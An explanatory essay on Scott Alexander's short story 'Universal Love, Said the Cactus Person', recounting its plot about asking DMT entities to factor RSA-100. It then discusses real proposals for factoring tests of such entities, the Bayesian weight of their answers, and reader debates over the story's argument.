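# "Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person": Scott Alexander's story about demanding proof of insight

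## What happens in the story?

*Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* is a short story by the American psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. He published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 21 April 2015. In it, a man takes a psychedelic drug, meets a cactus-shaped person and a big green bat, and asks them for the two prime factors of a certain 100-digit number. He could not factor the number himself, so a right answer would suggest that they are more than a hallucination. They tell him he is asking for the wrong thing, and most of the story is the argument that follows.

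Alexander was born in 1984 and studied philosophy before medicine. According to *Scott Alexander*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on him, he graduated from medical school in Cork, Ireland, in 2012 and did his residency in Michigan. He started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and wrote there about psychiatry, science, philosophy and politics, along with some fiction. In 2021 he moved to a successor blog. In its introductory post, *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, he listed eleven of the old blog's most popular pieces, and "Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person" is the only short story among them.

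The old blog grew out of what its members call the rationalist community, which Alexander describes as a mostly online subculture of people trying to tell truth from falsehood using probability theory, cognitive science and AI. Readers from that background expect a claim to come with evidence and with reasoning explicit enough for someone else to check. Many of them also judge actions by their results, a position called consequentialism. The census behind *2014 Survey Results* drew 1,503 responses from LessWrong, the community's main forum, and 60% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. LessWrong's readers were not exactly Alexander's readers, but the two groups overlapped a good deal, and the man in the story would have fitted in with either.

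The drug is DMT (N,N-dimethyltryptamine), a strong psychedelic. When people smoke it, the effects usually end within half an hour. DMT is also the main psychedelic ingredient of ayahuasca, a South American brew. Another plant in the brew blocks the enzyme that breaks down DMT, so the effects last for hours. Many users report meeting beings that seem to have minds and purposes of their own, and some come away convinced that these "DMT entities" really exist. Terence McKenna, an American writer and lecturer, made such meetings famous with his accounts of "machine elves".

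### The request

The story opens in the middle of the conversation. "Universal love," says the cactus person. "Transcendent joy," says the big green bat. The narrator says he is in favour of both, but first asks them for the prime factors of his number. The number, RSA-100, comes from a published set of factoring challenges and is a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes. They repeat their phrases. The cactus person says "Universal love" eleven times in the story, and nothing else until the last scene.

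The narrator tells the beings that he has been reading a blog by Scott McGreal about DMT entities, which led him to a paper by Marko Rodriguez that proposes asking such beings to factor large numbers. He then recites all hundred digits of his number again. The beings reply, "Universal love" and "Transcendent joy."

Between these exchanges the landscape keeps changing, and Alexander describes it in rhymed verse printed as ordinary paragraphs. "The sea was made of strontium; the beach was made of rye" has seven beats, like two lines of a ballad, and the next sentence ends with "sky" to rhyme with "rye". A quick reader may take the verse for slightly odd prose until more rhymes appear. When one reader complained about the syllable count of a later line, Alexander replied in the story's comments that Coleridge squeezes in extra syllables the same way in *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*.

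Alexander's descriptions of the scenery also mention psychiatric drugs. The stars are sertraline, an antidepressant, and they whirl around moons of quetiapine. Near the end the earth turns as green as clozapine. Quetiapine and clozapine are antipsychotics, so the vision's imagery includes drugs that psychiatrists prescribe to stop hallucinations.

The narrator asks whether there is anyone "more, uh, verbal" he could speak to. The bat begins to rotate in place, and on its other side is a bigger, greener bat with an ancient, wrinkled face. This bat tells him in verse, "Not splitting numbers / but joining Mind," and not seeking but finding. When the narrator says he doesn't follow, the bat takes him literally and tells him not to follow but to jump into the deep.

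The narrator then guesses that they mean all his "Western logocentric stuff" about factoring numbers to find the objective truth is missing the point, and that he ought to be doing something spiritual, with radical acceptance and enlightenment in it. He asks if that is about right, and the two of them repeat their phrases. The narrator has therefore already proposed, early on, the moral that many readers take from the story, and he keeps arguing anyway.

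### Three appeals

He first appeals to the beings' own goals. He says he wants to advance psychedelic research, not to gain money or fame. If they factor the number, he argues, people at home will believe that this place is real and important. Crowds will then take DMT, come to listen, and make more sense of the message than he can alone. This will eventually lead to more universal love and more of the other thing, whose name he has forgotten and the bat supplies.

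The bat answers that lovers love for the sake of the beloved, not to increase the amount of love in the world. It finishes with a pun: "And John Stuart is one of / the dark satanic mills". John Stuart Mill was a nineteenth-century English philosopher who defended utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. The "dark Satanic Mills" come from the William Blake poem sung as the hymn "Jerusalem", and people usually take them to be the factories of the Industrial Revolution. The bat leaves off Mill's surname so that the reader gets it from Blake's "mills". The pun criticizes adding up love in order to produce more of it, by comparing this to factory work.

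The narrator says, "I take it you're not consequentialists." He finds this stranger than their shapes. He had expected beings from another realm to have crazy goals, but these two praise enlightenment and won't do anything to bring about more of it. As far as he can tell, they can't even be modelled as wanting anything.

The narrator's second appeal is that such insights fade. He describes a college student who takes DMT, hears about universal love and wakes up saying that he finally understands what matters. The next day the student has to go to work, and the feeling lasts until his boss yells at him for using the wrong font in a report. Twenty years later he is a "slimy lawyer" at a party of slimy lawyers, telling the story of his week of transcendent joy as a joke and laughing along. The narrator expects the same to happen to him if he accepts the message now, while the rest of humanity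 stays stuck in greed and ignorance. He wants the factors so that they can all start on "a battle plan" for a lasting spiritual revolution.

This worry is old. In a well-known anecdote, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote down what felt like the secret of the universe while under ether. When he came round, he found he had written that a strong smell of turpentine prevailed throughout. One of the geysers in the story spouts turpentine, and a commenter quoted Holmes's sentence, though Alexander may not have had it in mind.

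A meteorite of pure delight hits the sea, and the narrator demands a better answer. The wrinkled face tells him that void never comes "from the Ministry of Void", which sounds like a reply to the battle plan, meaning that nobody reaches that state by organising for it. It adds that every Planck moment, the shortest meaningful interval in physics, is fit for eternal enjoyment, which implies that an insight loses nothing by being brief.

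The narrator half agrees. He says he believes there is a perspective from which time doesn't matter and one moment of recognition is as good as an eternity of it. But he would have that perspective only for a moment, and for the rest of his life he would be back inside time and believing in it. He compares this to the children's song about the hole in the bucket, in which a man needs straw to mend the bucket, a sharp knife to cut the straw, a wet stone to sharpen the knife, and a bucket to fetch water for the stone. Similarly, a person needs the timeless view in order not to mind that it was brief, but by the time he minds, he has lost it. The narrator wants a solution that works from inside time, and he asks how they can call the problem solved without one.

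He gets the refrain again, and the watery sun dissolves into rain. The cactus person hugs himself against the cold, and his spines pierce him.

The narrator's third argument is closer to abuse. He suggests that the beings may be so drunk on spiritual wisdom that they cannot think. If they had five IQ points between them, he says, they could use their cosmic consciousness to factor one number, and that would do more for their cause than centuries of enigmatic dreams. He shouts that they are too dumb to do it even when he guides them through every step.

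An earlier version of *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (Alexander, 2015) gave the narrator a gentler theory just before this outburst. He supposes that the world is an interference pattern between waves of Truth and waves of Beauty, and that either one is fatal undiluted. He borrows the idea from the religion of Raikoth, a country Alexander had invented. On this theory, the beings might be pure Beauty, or close to it, and so unable to understand reason at all. In that case nobody could combine their wisdom with reason until some perfected age at the end of history. Old comments under the story still discuss this passage, so Alexander seems to have cut it after publication.

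### The car

The narrator swears at them both and knows at once that he has gone too far. The bat turns again, around an axis other than the usual three, and reveals a bat "bigger and greener than which it was impossible to conceive". The phrase imitates Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian who defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. This third bat speaks in plain prose instead of verse. It calls the narrator "Sir" and asks him to imagine that he is sitting in the driver's seat of a car.

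The driver has sat in his car so long that he has forgotten he is in a seat, how to leave it, that he has legs, and even that he and the car are separate things. He drives superbly, works the headlights, wipers, stereo and air conditioning, and thinks he is a great master. He longs to go through the forest, into the river and up the high mountains, but no road goes there. A line of prophets has told him that he can reach these places through an ancient and terrible skill called "GETTING OUT OF THE CAR".

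The driver tries to learn how to get out of the car using what he already knows. He presses every button on the dashboard, but none of them gets him out. He drives every road on earth, but getting out is not a place he can drive to. The prophets tell him that it is fundamentally different from anything he has done so far. He takes this to mean stranger kinds of driving, so he tries going backwards, turning on his headlights at noon and steering into ditches on purpose. They also tell him that it is easier than any of the great drives he is proud of, but this doesn't help him either.

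Animals gather to listen as the bat goes on. At the top of the highest peak, the driver finds a sage and asks which series of buttons he should press to get out of the car. The sage says that buttons have nothing to do with it, but the driver asks again which series to press. He then suggests that if the sage changed the car's oil or rotated its tyres, his driving might improve enough to make getting out easy. The sage says that the tyres have nothing to do with it either, and the driver calls him a moron and drives away.

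The driver clearly stands for the narrator, who has just called the bat stupid. Asking for the factors corresponds to asking for the tyre rotation, because the driver wants help on his own terms and believes it will make the rest easy.

The narrator objects that the metaphor is "totally unfair." In his preferred version, people do get out of the car but find themselves back inside five minutes later, and he wants the sage to give him driving directions to a laboratory where researchers are studying that problem. The bat replies that the narrator believes this only because it is written on the windshield, and that he takes the windshield for reality because he won't get out of the car.

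The narrator then admits that he can't get out of the car. He says he wants to but needs help, and that the first step in helping him is to factor the number. The bat promises him that he doesn't need the number. He says he can't get out until the bat factors it, and the bat says it won't factor it until he gets out. They beg each other, then scream the two demands back and forth. The cactus person says, "Universal love."

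The narration still rhymes as the world collapses. The sky becomes a mouth, the sea falls in, and the narrator vomits over his own bed. This always happens to him eventually on DMT; he has a weak stomach and doubts that his supply is pure. The clock shows 11:55, so he has been away for about an hour and a half. He briefly considers taking more ayahuasca and going straight back, but decides he has almost no chance of getting anything more out of the bat, let alone the cactus person, and falls into a fitful sleep.

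### The last scene

The narrator tells the story in the first person until the final lines, which take place without him, "behind the veil" and across an infinite abyss. The dew that fell as rain rises from the ground, gathers into one great drop and becomes the watery sun again. The cactus person is counting on his spines. After a while he asks the bat, just out of curiosity, whether the answer was 37975227936943673922808872755445627854565536638199 times 40094690950920881030683735292761468389214899724061.

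"Yeah," says the big green bat. "That's what I got too."

Those are the correct factors, so in the story the two beings carry on after the narrator leaves. They understood his question and each worked out the answer separately. He was wrong to call them too stupid to factor the number and to suppose, in the earlier text, that they couldn't reason. The cactus person, who never said more than two words at a time to him, can also make small talk. It is less clear when they found the answer. The cactus person seems to finish only after the narrator has left. The bat has its answer ready when the cactus person asks, and it had told the narrator that it *wouldn't* factor the number, never that it couldn't. The narrator has gone to sleep without the factors or any proof, and he learns none of this. Neither he nor the reader finds out why the bat held to its condition.

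## What would the right factors prove, and has anyone tried?

If the bat had told the narrator the factors, he could have checked the answer without trusting the bat, even though he had no hope of finding it himself. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but someone who has only the product may never recover the primes.

A factoring test also fixes in advance what counts as success, because a semiprime has only one pair of prime factors. In the comments under the story on Slate Star Codex, one reader described seeking a less specific proof during a vision in a thunderstorm in 2006. The reader asked an entity for a sign of the supernatural, got an evasive reply and asked again, and the power in the apartment complex went out. The reader later tried to estimate the odds that this was chance, but gave up because there was no way to quantify all the events that would have passed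 for a sign.

### Rodriguez's proposal

The narrator says he got the idea from a paper by the computer scientist Marko Rodriguez, *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*. Dated 25 May 2006, it appeared in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration* in 2007. Rodriguez proposed experiments to find out what the DMT world is, and he considered three possibilities. The brain might make up a new hallucination on each trip, each user might return to a private world that stays the same between visits, or everyone who takes the drug might go to the same real place.

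Rodriguez proposed giving DMT to people who had never heard of its effects and telling them to expect only sights and sounds, to see how much of the experience comes from expectation. If they met beings anyway, the drug must be producing the encounters. He thought the psychiatrist Rick Strassman had already shown this in the early 1990s. Strassman gave DMT to 60 volunteers at the University of New Mexico, and 20% of them reported a world with intelligent beings in it. But Rodriguez's paper also describes these volunteers as experienced with such drugs, so they may well have known what to expect.

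Rodriguez turned to factoring to test the other two possibilities. The subject memorises a number beforehand, asks the beings to factor it, and brings back one prime. If the number is a semiprime, one is enough, since dividing by it gives the other. Rodriguez estimated that a subject gets about five minutes with the beings. To test whether their world continues between visits, the subject asks them to keep the answer until the next visit. To test whether everyone visits the same world, one person gives the beings the number and another, who has never seen it, tries to bring back a factor. Rodriguez worried that the two people might arrive in different parts of the DMT world, in which case the beings would need a way to pass the message along.

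Because people can hold only about seven items in mind, he suggested short numbers, such as 23,467 (31 × 757) and 122,333 (71 × 1,723). A blog post about the paper, Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits*, gives 12,233 as the example, probably a slip for 122,333, though it is also a semiprime (13 × 941). All of these numbers are too easy, because a patient person could factor them unaided. Dividing by each prime in turn factors 12,233 on the sixth try and 122,333 on the twentieth.

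A lucky guess is also possible, because every five-digit number that isn't prime has a prime factor below 317, and only 65 primes are that small. With numbers of this size, a single positive result wouldn't be enough to establish that the DMT world exists, although Rodriguez wrote that it would.

### The story's number

Alexander's narrator avoids this problem by using RSA-100. If he tried primes in turn, he would have to test more than 10^47 of them to find its smaller factor. Computers use faster methods, and by most accounts the mathematician Arjen Lenstra factored the number with one of them in 1991.

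The two factors in the story are easy to check partly by hand. They end in 199 and 061, and 199 × 61 = 12,139, so their product must end in 139, as the narrator's number does. The first digits match too. The factors begin with 37975 and 40095, and 3.7975 × 4.0095 is about 15.226, while the narrator's number begins with 15226.

But the factors have been public for decades. If the bat had recited them, the narrator could have been impressed, because he would have known that he hadn't looked them up. Nobody else would have had reason to be, which undermines his first appeal to the beings. One commenter on Slate Star Codex wrote that the obvious explanation would be that he had used a computer or Wikipedia and invented the story.

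### How far the evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule makes this more exact. After someone sees the evidence, the odds that the beings are real equal the starting odds multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence if they are real, divided by the chance of seeing it if they aren't. The numbers in the table below are all invented, and describe an outsider who hears the narrator's report and starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that the beings exist.

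| What the narrator reports | Chance if the beings are real | Chance if they aren't | Outsider's new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right factors of a published number | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 100,000 |
| Right factors of a number nobody is known to have factored | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 to 1 |
| No answer, where real beings would seldom help | 9 in 10 | almost certain | 1 to 1.1 million |
| No answer, where real beings would usually help | 1 in 10 | almost certain | 1 to 10 million |

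Correct factors of RSA-100 would be weak evidence to an outsider, because they are already published and cheating is easy. Correct factors of an unfactored number would move him from near-certain disbelief to even odds, but no further, because there is a small chance that somebody cracked the number or stole the answer. The narrator can rule out his own cheating, so the factors of RSA-100 might persuade him roughly as much as those of an unfactored number would persuade everyone else.

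How strongly a refusal suggests that the beings aren't real depends on what real beings would be like. A Slate Star Codex commenter argued that a being who won't do arithmetic is much more likely to be unreal, because a feeling of universal joy is easy to fake and arithmetic is hard. A reader commenting on Qualia Computing's *Estimated Cost of the DMT Machine Elves Prime Factorization Experiment* made a similar point, comparing the test to the Randi Prize, the magician James Randi's long-standing offer of money to anyone who could demonstrate supernatural powers. The reader thought that proving contact with a superior intelligence ought to be fairly easy, so a contact who refuses is suspect.

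That follows only if such beings would usually cooperate. If they help one asker in ten, a refusal barely lowers the odds that they are real, and ten refusals in a row cut those odds only to about a third. If they help nine in ten, a single refusal cuts the odds to a tenth. The figure for ten refusals also assumes that each request has an independent chance of success. Beings with a fixed policy of refusing, as the bat seems to have, would refuse every time, so asking again would not help distinguish them from hallucinations.

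### What a right answer leaves open

Even if someone came back with the factors of a number that nobody was known to have factored, fraud would remain possible. Whoever made the number by multiplying two primes could have kept the primes, and someone else could have stolen them. One Slate Star Codex commenter suggested treating the opening digits of pi as one huge number, which nobody could have rigged. Most numbers chosen this way have small factors that anyone can find, so the impressive result would be a large factor.

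The factors might also come from the asker's own brain. Rodriguez accepted that a right answer could mean the drug had expanded the subject's mathematical abilities, and a commenter suggested that the drug might unlock a savant's talent for factoring. This seems unlikely, but people have done surprising calculations. Another commenter partly remembered one by the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat. In 1643 Marin Mersenne asked him whether 100,895,598,169 was prime, and Fermat replied that it was 112,303 × 898,423, though nobody knows for certain how he found the factors.

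Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who studies consciousness at the Qualia Research Institute, warned in *Break Out of the Simulation Day* (2019) that people who set out to prove the beings real might instead discover that the drugged brain is good at certain calculations. He thought a hard enough problem would settle the question, such as factoring a 3,000-digit number in ten seconds.

Rodriguez's two-person version deals with this more directly. The person who brings back the factor has never seen the number, so hidden talent wouldn't help. The two could still cheat by talking beforehand.

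Even if the beings were real and brilliant at arithmetic, their advice might be bad, so the right factors would be no reason to follow it. A Slate Star Codex commenter imagined the bat and the cactus person giving the right factors and then recommending that humanity kill 99% of its members to maximise happiness. Someone replied that it still makes sense to establish first that the beings exist, because advice from a quirk of human brains is unlikely to be worth following. But another reader asked why random aliens should give better advice than the less accessible parts of a human brain.

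The last question seems right to me only as far as it goes.

A being that factored a huge number would deserve to be taken seriously about mathematics, and perhaps about whatever else can be calculated. But the narrator would still have to judge its advice on how to love people by trying it or thinking it through, as he would a friend's. Rodriguez never claimed otherwise, and wrote that his method was not concerned with the subjects' spiritual enlightenment.

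### Attempts and a feasibility estimate

James Kent, a former editor of *Entheogen Review* and *Trip* magazine, has tried a small version of the test. According to Singing to the Plants, he asked a DMT elf for a prime factor of 23,788, and the elf showed him an "undulating Twinkie on rotating lotus, squirting". Kent had long doubted that the beings were real. A correct answer would have proved nothing, because 23,788 is even and 2 is obviously one of its prime factors.

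The writer Gwern Branwen worked out what a serious attempt would involve in a comment under the story, which he later expanded into a page called *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate* (2015). He ruled out the published RSA numbers, even the unfactored ones, because he thought independent beings so improbable that a right answer would show only that someone had stolen the factors or hacked a computer. The smallest unfactored number in the set had 220 digits when he first wrote. By March 2025 people had factored everything from RSA-220 to RSA-250, leaving RSA-260 as the smallest. Gwern wanted a number of at least 800 digits, to put it out of reach of an organisation with millions of processors.

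Trained mnemonists can memorise 800 digits in an hour, and Gwern guessed that a beginner would need about 30 hours of practice. Bringing the answer back is harder, because the prime factors together have about as many digits as the number itself, and the asker has to memorise them during a DMT trip. As a fallback, he suggested a 400-digit number, whose largest factor might have about 200 digits. In 2015, the record for memorising digits spoken at one per second was 456.

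The test also requires the person asking to meet a being during the trip. Gwern used Rodriguez's figure of 20% as the chance of an encounter on each trip. But that figure was the share of Strassman's volunteers who reported beings, and the 60 volunteers received more than 400 doses in total, so the rate per trip may well have been lower.

Then the asker must remember to make the request. Nobody had measured how often people manage this on DMT, so Gwern used the success rate from Stephen LaBerge's studies of lucid dreaming, in which sleepers tried to signal from inside a dream by moving their eyes in an agreed pattern. They succeeded roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Combining the two rates gives about one request for every 19 trips. A commenter objected that memorising hundreds of digits takes far more presence of mind than moving one's eyes, and suggested repeating them aloud to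 a recorder instead.

Suppose the asker manages ten requests and gets no right answers. Gwern calculated that, if every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 28%. Beings who answered correctly that often would fail ten times in a row about one time in 27. So after about 190 trips, the asker would have ruled out only beings who answer correctly more often than that.

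Gwern had thought this might make a fun self-experiment, and he estimated that a few requests would cost under $1,000. But he was discouraged by the numbers and by the risk of getting a partial or underwhelming answer. He added that even one request wasn't worth the money on any reasonable estimate of the chance that the beings exist.

### Other questions to ask

Several commenters on Slate Star Codex looked for questions with shorter answers, and one suggested asking for a hash collision. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and a collision is a pair of different texts that give the same string. Collisions must exist for the widely used function SHA-256, because there are more possible texts than strings, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The commenter wanted the beings to compose a rhyming couplet whose two lines gave the same SHA-256 string. The couplet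 would be much easier to remember than 800 digits, and anyone could check it.

Gwern preferred factoring because he argued that any intelligent being might know about primes, whereas SHA-256 is a human invention. He was also less confident that hash functions like it would remain unbroken. Another commenter thought cryptographers trusted hash functions more than they trusted RSA. Both kinds of puzzle can stop working as proof if people learn to solve them. A commenter had recommended SHA-1, an older hash function with no known collisions in 2015, but researchers published a collision in 2017.

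The asker wouldn't have to memorise a number beforehand if they requested an exceptionally long prime gap, a stretch of consecutive whole numbers with no primes in it. They would need to remember only where the gap starts, in 39 digits or fewer. The commenter who proposed this thought that any advanced civilisation would have studied prime gaps, so even a being with no great talent for arithmetic might be able to look one up. He also pointed out that the asker's memory limits the strength of the evidence. Someone could guess ten digits correctly by luck one time in ten billion, so bringing back ten digits can multiply the odds by at most ten billion.

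People asked spirits questions like this long before computers. Commenters mentioned folk advice that anyone bothered by a ghost at night should leave a jar of uncounted beans by the bed, ask the ghost how many there are, and count them in the morning. One reader remembered a bean superstition from a Texas childhood, though another thought the jar was an internet story of uncertain origin.

Another commenter pointed to a Zen tale in the collection *101 Zen Stories*. A man's dead wife haunts him every night and repeats everything he has said and done. A Zen master tells him to grab a handful of soybeans and ask her how many he is holding. He does, and she disappears, because she knew only what he knew and he hadn't counted the beans. The factoring test works the same way, though the narrator hopes his bat is real, while the man wanted to be rid of his ghost.

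### Where testing stands

Gómez-Emilsson sorted the possible tests into three classes. In the first, the beings reveal a fact that the asker couldn't know, such as what is in a sealed box or tomorrow's lottery numbers. In the second, they solve a problem too hard for the asker's brain, as in the factoring test. In the third, they physically disturb the asker's nervous system in a way it couldn't manage alone. He had seen no credible report of the first kind succeeding, and he predicted that someone would eventually make a serious attempt at the second.

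He himself proposed a physical test. He argued that each brain has natural patterns of vibration, much as a guitar has its own sound. If recordings of a brain on DMT showed patterns it couldn't produce by itself, as if a guitar sounded like a saxophone, something outside might be driving it. He expected the test to find no such patterns.

*Traces of the Other*, a 2026 preprint by the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and Niffe Hermansson, returns to hidden facts. It starts from Hoffman's theory that reality consists of interacting conscious agents and that human senses show only a small part of it. On this view, DMT might change what a person can perceive so that they become aware of other agents. The abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *The Mathematical Architecture of Altered Consciousness*, proposes to test whether outside facts can shape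 a DMT experience, and whether two people's experiences match in ways that chance wouldn't explain. It doesn't assert that the beings are real.

The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes two of the experiments. In one, a computer in a sealed room shows blue or yellow at random, and a person on DMT tries to learn the colour from a being. In the other, two people in separate rooms try to pass a random word between them through a being they both meet. Both would use a method that keeps the DMT state going for up to an hour, which would remove Rodriguez's five-minute limit.

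The colour test has an advantage over factoring because nobody can calculate a random colour, so a hidden talent for arithmetic couldn't explain success. The subject also has much less to remember. But a single right answer is weak evidence, since a guess is right half the time. Matching the million-to-one evidence in the invented example above would take about twenty right answers in a row, and the experimenters would have to be sure that no information had leaked out of the room.

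The authors also argue that people from different cultures describe beings so similar that they are hard to explain as ordinary hallucinations. Rodriguez had already suggested a simpler explanation, which is that DMT may act on the parts of the brain that represent humanlike figures. Since people have similar brains, they would see similar beings. Gómez-Emilsson likewise compared the brain to a game engine that can generate gods and devils as characters.

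According to The Debrief, the authors still treat hallucination as the default explanation and concede that the beings may not cooperate. They designed the experiments to give negative results if no outside beings exist. Uncooperative beings would also produce negative results, so a failure would be strong evidence only against the existence of beings willing to name a colour.

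## Who has the better argument, the narrator or the bat?

By the last scene the reader knows that the beings exist and can factor numbers, but this doesn't settle their quarrel with the narrator. The bat may still have no good reason to refuse him proof, though the narrator might get nothing out of it even if he deserves it.

### The bat's case

The bat's main claim is that getting out of the car is something a person does, and that no collection of facts can substitute for doing it. A small example from ordinary life is a commenter on Slate Star Codex who had learned to hold open the Eustachian tubes, which run from the ears to the throat, by noticing how they popped during a yawn and gradually isolating the muscles. An anatomy book could have shown where the muscles were, but the commenter would still have had to learn to control them by trying.

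A commenter called PD took this further, arguing that explaining and building models are kinds of driving, so waiting for a satisfactory explanation keeps the driver in the car. If PD is right, nobody could give convincing reasons in advance, so the bat's failure to do so doesn't count against it.

The bat could add that proof wouldn't have helped the student who takes DMT and goes back to his job. Another commenter imagined that the narrator gets his factors and everyone accepts that the bat's world is real. People would still want the same things as before, and the student would still have to write his report and have his boss shout at him about the font.

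This is a good objection to the narrator's hope that crowds of believers will bring about universal love, but a weaker one to his interest in research. When he rewrites the bat's metaphor, he asks for directions to a laboratory that studies why people end up back in the car. Proof might persuade somebody to fund that laboratory, even if it wouldn't keep the student enlightened.

The bat also says in verse that lovers don't love in order to increase the amount of love in the world. It seems right about that. If a man visits a sick friend only because he has calculated that visits raise the world's total of affection, the friend has reason to doubt that the man loves him. But a man who loves his friend will still fetch medicine for him. Loving people for their own sake usually includes helping them, so the verse explains why the bat doesn't try to maximise love, but not why it refuses a small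 favour to someone who is begging for it.

### The narrator's case

The narrator cannot tell whether the bat is a guide, a liar or a product of his own brain. One commenter pointed out that, from the driver's seat, a person really outside the car looks the same as someone making the whole thing up. Another, chosenonemore, suggested that the being first tap on the window, so that the driver knows there is an outside, and then discuss with him whether he should join it.

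Many people who take DMT have reason to ask the same question. *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* analysed 3,778 experiences that users posted to Reddit between 2009 and 2018. Users reported meeting beings in 45.5% of these experiences, and the being acted as a companion, teacher or guide in about a third of those encounters.

PD advised doubters to take a psychedelic and judge for themselves. Jiro, another commenter, replied that the drug might also alter their judgment. If a machine rewired people's brains to make them believe in homeopathy, their belief would not be evidence that homeopathy works. PD answered that he was recommending an experience, not a belief, and that people could draw their own conclusions from it. But they would still draw those conclusions with a brain the drug had changed. The factoring test avoids this problem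 because the narrator can check the answer by multiplying when he is sober.

The narrator also thinks the beings are neglecting their own cause by passing up a larger audience. Deiseach, a Catholic commenter, thought a larger audience might ruin what it came for, with tour companies selling package trips and customers asking for a refund if they didn't feel at one with the universe. Alexander replied that the narrator understands this and thinks enlightenment can reach large numbers of people only if someone turns it into a commodity. He wasn't sure he could write a convincing answer for the beings, "assuming they do indeed support enlightenment."

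Even if the bat is right that getting out is a skill, it is a poor teacher. A commenter, Tracy W, remembered her parents trying to get her to pronounce "th". She made much better progress with a speech therapist, who told her where to put her tongue. Another reader, chaosmage, described meditation by rewriting the bat's speech so that it told the narrator to drive somewhere dark, stop, turn off the headlights and turn on the light inside the car. The bat might object that the narrator would treat any instructions as more buttons to press, but it could have tried giving some.

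### Does the insight last?

The narrator's second appeal rests on the factual claim that the student's change of heart "never lasts". The best-known evidence on this comes from surveys. In 2020 Alan Davis and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published an online survey of 2,561 people who had met a being after inhaling DMT, asking each about their most memorable encounter. The emotions they most often reported, in themselves and in the being, were love, kindness and joy, which is close to the refrain in the story. They rated the encounter among the most meaningful experiences of their lives and credited it with lasting improvements in life satisfaction and sense of purpose. More than half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were.

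If the respondents are right about themselves, "never" is false. But the survey was unlikely to include the narrator's slimy lawyer. He now tells his story as a joke, so even if he had seen the invitation to describe an encounter with a DMT being, he might not have thought it worth his time. The researchers also asked for the most memorable encounter, had no comparison group, and hadn't measured anyone beforehand. And people who feel more loving aren't always easier to live with, so someone would have to ask their families whether they are.

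Michael, Luke and Robinson (2021), in *An Encounter With the Other*, list retrospective design and uncontrolled use among the limits of online surveys. They interviewed people who had just taken DMT in their usual settings. According to *Computational spirits*, a paper on the neuroscience of encounters with beings, 34 of the 36 experiences involved one. Interviewing people so soon makes them less likely to have forgotten or embroidered the experience, but it can't show what is left of it years later.

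*Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"*, an earlier study, suggests that practising with other people may matter. It compared people who had met God, or something like God, on different drugs. The DMT and ayahuasca groups differed on only a few of 76 questions about the experience and its consequences, but the DMT group reported smaller improvements in their social relationships. The researchers noted that this fits the use of ayahuasca in organised religious groups. The student in the story takes DMT and has a boss, but nobody to practise with. The people surveyed chose their own drug, though, so those who joined a religious group may already have differed from the others.

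The study that comes closest to testing the lawyer's case is older and used a different drug. In 1962 Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to ten theology students during a Good Friday service in Boston, and a placebo to ten others. About 25 years later Rick Doblin traced seven of the ten who had taken the drug. All seven still thought the experience had been genuinely mystical in part, and counted it among the high points of their spiritual lives. Their conviction had lasted longer than the narrator allows for his student's. But seven people is a very small sample, and theology students have more occasions than lawyers to recall such an experience.

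People also disagree about what counts as lasting. In a MetaFilter discussion of *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, a user called naju complained that the narrator and the beings share a Western fantasy of enlightenment as a permanent escape from time and worldly concerns. Naju thought an experience could leave someone with lasting compassion even if they still had a job and obligations. On that view, the student can go back to work without losing what he gained, but he loses it when he stops caring about people.

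The narrator could make the weaker claim that insight often fades when people have no practice or community to sustain it. None of these studies rules that out, and it would be enough for his appeal. Onyomi, a commenter who meditates daily, offered a version of this claim, comparing DMT to someone lifting a driver with wasted legs out of his car, laying him on the lawn for a few minutes and then putting him back. In this analogy, meditation builds up the driver's legs. Meditation would then be a solution that works from inside time, as the narrator asked, and it doesn't need any prime factors. Other commenters said they had tried meditation and it did nothing for them.

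### "Can't" and "won't"

The shouting match near the end makes the two sides look equally stubborn. Jiro called this a false symmetry, because the narrator doesn't know how to get out of the car, whereas the beings know how to factor the number and refuse. Jiro thought Alexander couldn't have avoided the problem, since if the beings couldn't factor the number, nothing in the story would show that they weren't hallucinations.

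The bat wouldn't accept this description. The narrator says he can't get out, but the bat says he *won't*. If the bat is right, both sides are refusing and their positions are symmetrical again. A commenter who practises hypnosis agreed with the bat and thought that "I can't" is often a refusal to try. In the commenter's view, if the narrator really wanted to learn, he would sit in silence for a few minutes and intend to get out, even without knowing how.

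But people can also be unable to do something *yet*. Another commenter's guitar teacher kept insisting that the commenter could play barre chords, which require one finger to hold down several strings. Learning them took three years, and by then the commenter had left the teacher. The teacher was right about what the pupil could eventually do, but saying so didn't help. If the narrator is like this pupil, Jiro's objection stands, because the narrator asks for something the beings can do, while the bat demands something the narrator can't do on the spot.

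Jiro also complained that the story's real beings happen to dislike the one activity that would distinguish them from fakes. James Picone, another commenter, suggested that this might be no accident, because questions about existence and evidence could be "car-talk" that stops making sense outside the car. He admitted that this would make being outside a kind of ignorance that nobody inside the car could question. His suggestion also fits badly with the ending, in which the cactus person does the sum out of curiosity.

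Deiseach defended the beings with a different comparison. A fireman tells a man that his building is on fire, but the man won't follow him to the exit until the fireman says whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream is better. The question seems as silly to the fireman as the factoring request might to the bat. In John Schilling's version, thieves in the neighbourhood have been dressing up as firemen to get people out of their flats, and their taste in ice cream gives them away, so a real fireman should answer the question. Schilling thought there were too many frauds selling enlightenment for anyone to trust a stranger by default. His version is closer to the narrator's position, since the man in Deiseach's example could probably smell smoke. Even in Deiseach's example, the fireman could answer the question in a second.

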